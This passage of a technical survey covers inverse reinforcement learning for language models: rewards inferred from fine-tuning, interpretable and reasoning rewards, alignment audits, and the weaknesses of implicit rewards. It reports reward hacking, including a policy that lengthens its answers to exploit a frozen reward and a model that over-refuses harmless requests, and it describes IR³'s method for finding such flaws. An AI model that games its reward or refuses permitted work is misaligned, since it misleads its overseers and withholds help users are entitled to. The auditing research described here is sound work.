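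(total reward of the expert's answer) − V(prompt).

Adding and subtracting V(s) at every token turns the total reward into

Σ log π(a|s) + V(prompt) − V(finished answer).

A finished answer has a value of zero and V(prompt) cancels, which leaves Σ log π(a|s), the quantity that fine-tuning maximises. In 2024, *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had already described inverse soft-Q-learning as maximum likelihood plus a regularising term, and reported that this term helped models keep their answers varied.

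The equivalence does not remove the shaping ambiguity, but the ambiguity does less harm here than in robotics because adding a token always has the same effect. The simplest choice of reward is log π. Training on it with an entropy bonus at β = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model. Training on it without the bonus favours short answers, because every extra token adds a negative number to the total.

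Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

reward of a token = log π_final − log π_halfway.

A token's reward is positive if the token became more likely in the second half of training. In one problem, a worker earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that rate for overtime. When the researchers changed 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution, the wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards of most other tokens hardly changed.

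They fine-tuned four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further on this reward with the same prompts. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the resulting models' answers to those of the fine-tuned models in 55–63% of comparisons on a set of hard questions called Arena-Hard. Without the halfway copy, the figure was 40–48%. Rewarding each token separately mattered less for most of the models. On the AlpacaEval questions, Gemma-3-4B won 66.7% of comparisons with token-level rewards and 65.6% with the whole reward given at the end of the answer. The difference was large only for Mistral-7B, at 61.0% against 46.6%.

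The formula for the KL-penalised optimum suggests where the improvement comes from. Suppose the probability of a good answer was 20% halfway through fine-tuning and 40% at the end. With β = 1 and a KL penalty for departing from the final model, training on the new reward multiplies the answer's odds by the same factor as the second half of fine-tuning did, raising its probability to 64%. The method thus moves the model further in the direction fine-tuning was already taking it, which can produce better answers whether or not the difference between the halfway and final copies resembles anything the expert valued.

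Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. But the theorem requires a penalty on the reward, which their equivalence leaves out, so it does not apply to ordinary fine-tuning.

### A reward over eight features

A reward computed from billions of parameters is hard to inspect, so *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED, a method for learning a reward that a person can read. PARED describes each answer by eight numbers: its length, the proportions of several topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a larger language model. A logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products estimates the probability D that an answer is a demonstration rather than one generated by the policy. The reward is log D. As in GAIL, PARED refits D while the policy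 learns.

Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from another language model, GPT-5.1, which wrote 4,000 answers, half for adults and half for children. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model to the original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, excluding ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
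| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then training on the two scores | 73.8% | – |

When demonstrations were plentiful, plain imitation beat the learned reward, which was most useful as a second stage after imitation. The reward did better when there were few demonstrations, probably because a regression on eight features needs much less data than a language model does. Some of the gain may also come from two of PARED's features, which are supplied by a model with 27 billion parameters and are not available to imitation. When the researchers repeated the test with Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuning followed by PARED won 61.8% of comparisons, but fine-tuning followed by training on the two scores alone won 75.9%.

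Because the reward has so few terms, the researchers could see how the policy exploited it. When they fitted the regression once and froze it, length had a large positive weight. The policy's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens on average, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the regression scored the policy's answers above the demonstrations about 92% of the time, and the win rate was 58.1%. Refitting the regression during training kept the average at about 648 tokens. Leaving length out of the features worked almost as well as refitting, with a win rate of 83.7% even under a frozen reward.

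PARED's weights, like those in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, describe how the demonstrations differ from the policy's current answers. They are a poor guide once the policy has moved far from those answers. If the policy matched the demonstrations on all eight features, D would be one half everywhere. PARED therefore gives a readable training signal, but not a lasting description of what the demonstrator wants.

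### Rewards for steps of reasoning

Imitation can also make a model worse. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write four solutions to each of 14,000 mathematics and programming problems, and compared behaviour cloning with other ways of using these solutions to train two smaller models. Their own method infers a reward for every token of a solution, using a version of guided cost learning in which the language model being trained is the sampler. They add this reward, with a small weight, to the usual reward for a correct final answer. The table shows the average percentage of test problems that each model solved at the first attempt.

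| Training | Maths, Qwen2.5-3B | Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | Maths, Qwen3-4B | Coding, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Reward for correct answers | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| Cloning, then reward for correct answers | 25.7 | 21.6 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

Copying Claude's solutions lowered every average, while using a reward inferred from the same solutions raised them all. This is good evidence that inferring a reward can get something from demonstrations that imitation does not. A small model may be unable to work the way a stronger model does, but it can still learn to recognise which of its own attempts come closer to the stronger model's.

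Some of the margins are small, though. On mathematics, rePIRL beat training on correct answers alone by 1.8 points with the smaller model. About three quarters of that lead came from AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition in which rePIRL solved three problems and the other method solved one. The gains in coding and for the larger model were broader.

To stabilise training, Wu and colleagues add the policy's own correct solutions to the expert's, so the inferred reward depends partly on a program that checks answers as well as on the demonstrations. In another test, they dropped the reward for correct answers and trained the policy on the inferred reward alone. The smaller model's score on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 46% to about 60%, compared with 52% for cloning and 64% for training on correct answers.

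A related method in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts adversarial IRL to written chains of reasoning, including medical ones. It too produces a reward for the reasoning process, which developers can use in training and when the finished model answers questions.

### Inferring what a model was trained for

In an audit, the language model is the demonstrator. The auditor compares its answers with those of the reference policy, and needs only samples from the two models, not their probabilities. Suppose the auditor has two answers to the same prompt, x and y, one from the trained model π and one from π_ref. If π is the KL-penalised optimum, the odds that x is the one from the trained model are

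π(x)π_ref(y) / [π(y)π_ref(x)] = exp(β(R(x) − R(y))),

because Z cancels. This is the Bradley–Terry formula. In the earlier example of the student's email, a complete answer is worth 2 and a blunt one 0. Given one of each at β = 1, the odds are e², or 7.4 to 1, that the complete answer came from the trained model. An auditor can therefore recover differences in reward, multiplied by β, by training a classifier to tell the two models' answers apart.

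Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, made an early attempt at such an audit with a different technique, a maximum-margin method like those of the early 2000s. They studied models trained with RLHF to write less toxic text, and fitted a reward network to the models' internal activations. They knew the original objective, so they could check the recovered rewards against it. The rewards approximated the objective, and new models trained on them were often no more toxic than the originals. But the method returned only one of the many rewards that fitted, and its success depended on the size of the model.

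In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) instead compute a posterior over rewards, as Ramachandran and Amir did for small MDPs. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and collected short continuations of the same prompts from before and after training. Their candidate rewards are weighted sums of the model's internal features, and each pair of continuations updates the posterior through the Bradley–Terry formula.

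For Llama-3.1-8B, the inferred rewards of toxic and non-toxic text differed by 1.8 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.3 for a model with 1 billion parameters. Helpfulness was harder, and the inferred reward ranked the trained model's answer above the original model's in about 73% of pairs for both sizes. Even a perfect reward would not reach 100%, because the two models sometimes give equally good answers.

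Bou and colleagues supplied the pairs in five batches and found that the posterior narrowed with each one, which they interpret as a reduction in ambiguity. The narrowing shows that fewer weighted sums remain plausible, but not that the true reward is among them. They also found that the reward was most uncertain for text unlike the training data, with a correlation of 0.989 between uncertainty and distance from that data. Much of that correlation follows from using a linear model, in which both quantities grow with the squares of the features. An auditor can still use the uncertainty to identify unfamiliar text, but not to check whether the reward is right for familiar text.

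In their most demanding test, they retrained the original model on the posterior's average reward. The model retrained on the reward from the first batch wandered off topic, repeated itself or stopped mid-sentence. Rewards from later batches reduced toxicity about as much as the true classifier did. An auditor could run this test without knowing the true reward, by comparing the retrained model with the one under audit. Passing the test shows that the inferred reward can reproduce the effect of training, but other rewards might reproduce it too.

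### Finding the flaw in a reward

Models sometimes earn high rewards without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if a reward model slightly favours long answers, a language model may learn to pad its answers. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use IRL to find such flaws after training. They show a network one answer from the trained model and four from the original model, and train it to pick out the trained model's answer. The calculation for two answers extends to five, so the network's scores should match the training reward up to scale and a constant for each prompt.

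The reconstruction was tested on versions of Llama-2-7B trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. GPT-4 preferred new models trained on the reconstructed rewards to the original trained models in 46–49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference. DPO copied the trained model's behaviour slightly more closely, but it produces no separate reward network to examine.

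Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to see what the network rewards. This second network rewrites each pattern of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The reward is a weighted sum of the activations, so each feature adds or subtracts a definite amount. They take 100 to 500 answers that they know to be hacked and flag the features that contribute far more to the reward in those answers than usual.

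In a model that had learned to write overlong answers, this identified 22 features, which correspond to wordy elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists. In a model that refused too many requests, the flagged features included stock refusals and hedging phrases. Across three kinds of hacking, the total contribution of the flagged features ranked a hacked answer above a normal one 86–91% of the time. For overlong answers the figure was 88%, compared with 79% for a simple rule of thumb. Further training that penalised the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the model still refused 91% of harmful ones.

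The method needs examples of hacking, so it cannot discover a kind of hacking that nobody has thought of. More data would not remove this limit. A reward may favour cautious answers because its designers wanted caution or because of an accident in their data, and the trained model would behave the same way either way. Someone has to judge which parts of the reward are flaws, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has to make normative assumptions about a person.

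Bou and Beigi and their colleagues also worked under favourable conditions, because they had the model from just before training and knew that a single reward explained the change. A developer may have that earlier model, but an outside auditor often won't, and comparing with the wrong reference policy can reverse the order of the inferred rewards. A commercial model has usually gone through several stages of training with different rewards, and these studies do not test whether an auditor could separate those rewards.

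### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

The original DPO paper left open whether its implicit reward would generalise as well as a separate, explicit reward model. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. Both can start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same loss. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, while the implicit reward is (1/β) log(π/π_ref), which depends on the probability of each token.

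For example, suppose a model can reply "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Nope", each with a probability of 25%, and people prefer "Yes" to "No". If training changes only the final layer, it raises the raw score of "Yes" and lowers that of "No", but does not change the scores of "Sure" and "Nope". The table shows the result when the score of "Yes" rises by one unit and that of "No" falls by one, with β = 1.

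| Reply | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25% | 53.4% | 0.76 |
| Sure | 25% | 19.7% | −0.24 |
| Nope | 25% | 19.7% | −0.24 |
| No | 25% | 7.2% | −1.24 |

Although "Sure" means the same as "Yes", its reward has fallen and is no higher than that of "Nope". Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, for one-word answers and fixed internal representations, an implicit reward model never learns to rank two words that were absent from its training data, whereas an explicit one can if the network represents "Sure" and "Yes" similarly.

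For longer answers, they derive how one training step changes the reward of a new answer. In an explicit model, the reward rises if the new answer's representation is closer to that of the preferred answer than to that of the rejected one. In an implicit model, every pair of tokens from the two answers contributes a term, which can be negative when the tokens differ, so training on a good answer can lower the reward of a paraphrase.

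Razin and colleagues checked this with four statements of agreement, labelled as preferred, and four of disagreement. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank the original statements perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. They then trained on ordinary chat data, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

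| Test answers | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Implicit rewards do better in the last row, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Implicit rewards are therefore not worse at everything, but they are particularly weak when the wording changes.

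Razin and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that an implicit reward model has the harder job because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used a puzzle in which the answer is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit ones, but could not produce any. This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much the probability of an answer has risen relative to π_ref. Raising that probability from one in a billion to one in a million gives a large reward to an answer that the model will almost never write.

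The implicit-reward formula is exact only at the optimum, so these results do not contradict it. The same weakness could affect the token rewards that Li and colleagues read from a fine-tuned model, although Razin and colleagues tested only rewards learned from comparisons. The audits by Bou, Beigi and their colleagues fit a separate reward to internal representations, which should make them less sensitive to wording.

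### Agents that act over many steps

An audit of single answers can base its behavioural model on a known training objective. It is less clear what to assume about a language model acting as an agent in an environment. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent can see its whole environment, maximises its reward perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language model agents.

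They did not run an IRL algorithm, but their experiments show a problem that one would face. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square. It chose the best move less often as the grids grew larger and had more walls. An observer who assumed a fixed β would infer a lower reward for reaching the goal, but the more likely explanation is that the task was harder.

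Some grids also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. An observer who applied the exp(R) model to those two routes with β = 1 would conclude that the key was worth about 0.7 units of reward. The agent may instead have a habit of treating keys as useful, or may have misunderstood the task. In any of these cases, the inferred reward would predict the agent's choices on similar grids, but it would be little help in predicting what the agent would do with a key elsewhere.

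Reasoning causes a more technical problem. The model reasons in writing before it moves, and by the time it finishes, the probability of its chosen move is close to 1. If it went left in six runs out of ten, the log-odds of left against right would be 0.4, but a single run that had settled on left might give that move a probability of 99.9%, with log-odds of 6.9. Most of the randomness is in the reasoning, so an observer who uses only the probability of the final move will greatly overestimate the difference in value between the moves. Arghal and colleagues therefore estimated the policy from how often the model made each move over repeated runs, which is practical in a small grid but takes a lot of computation for long tasks.

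They also trained small classifiers to read the agent's beliefs from its activations. The classifiers recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map. So a move that looks like a mistake or an odd preference may make sense if the agent has a false belief about where things are. As in the poker example, evidence about how the agent decides can distinguish between explanations that fit its behaviour equally well.

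GPT-OSS-20B is a small model. A more capable agent would make fewer mistakes on these grids, which would make it easier to tell inability from indifference. But its behaviour would also reveal less of the reward, as with any near-optimal demonstrator.
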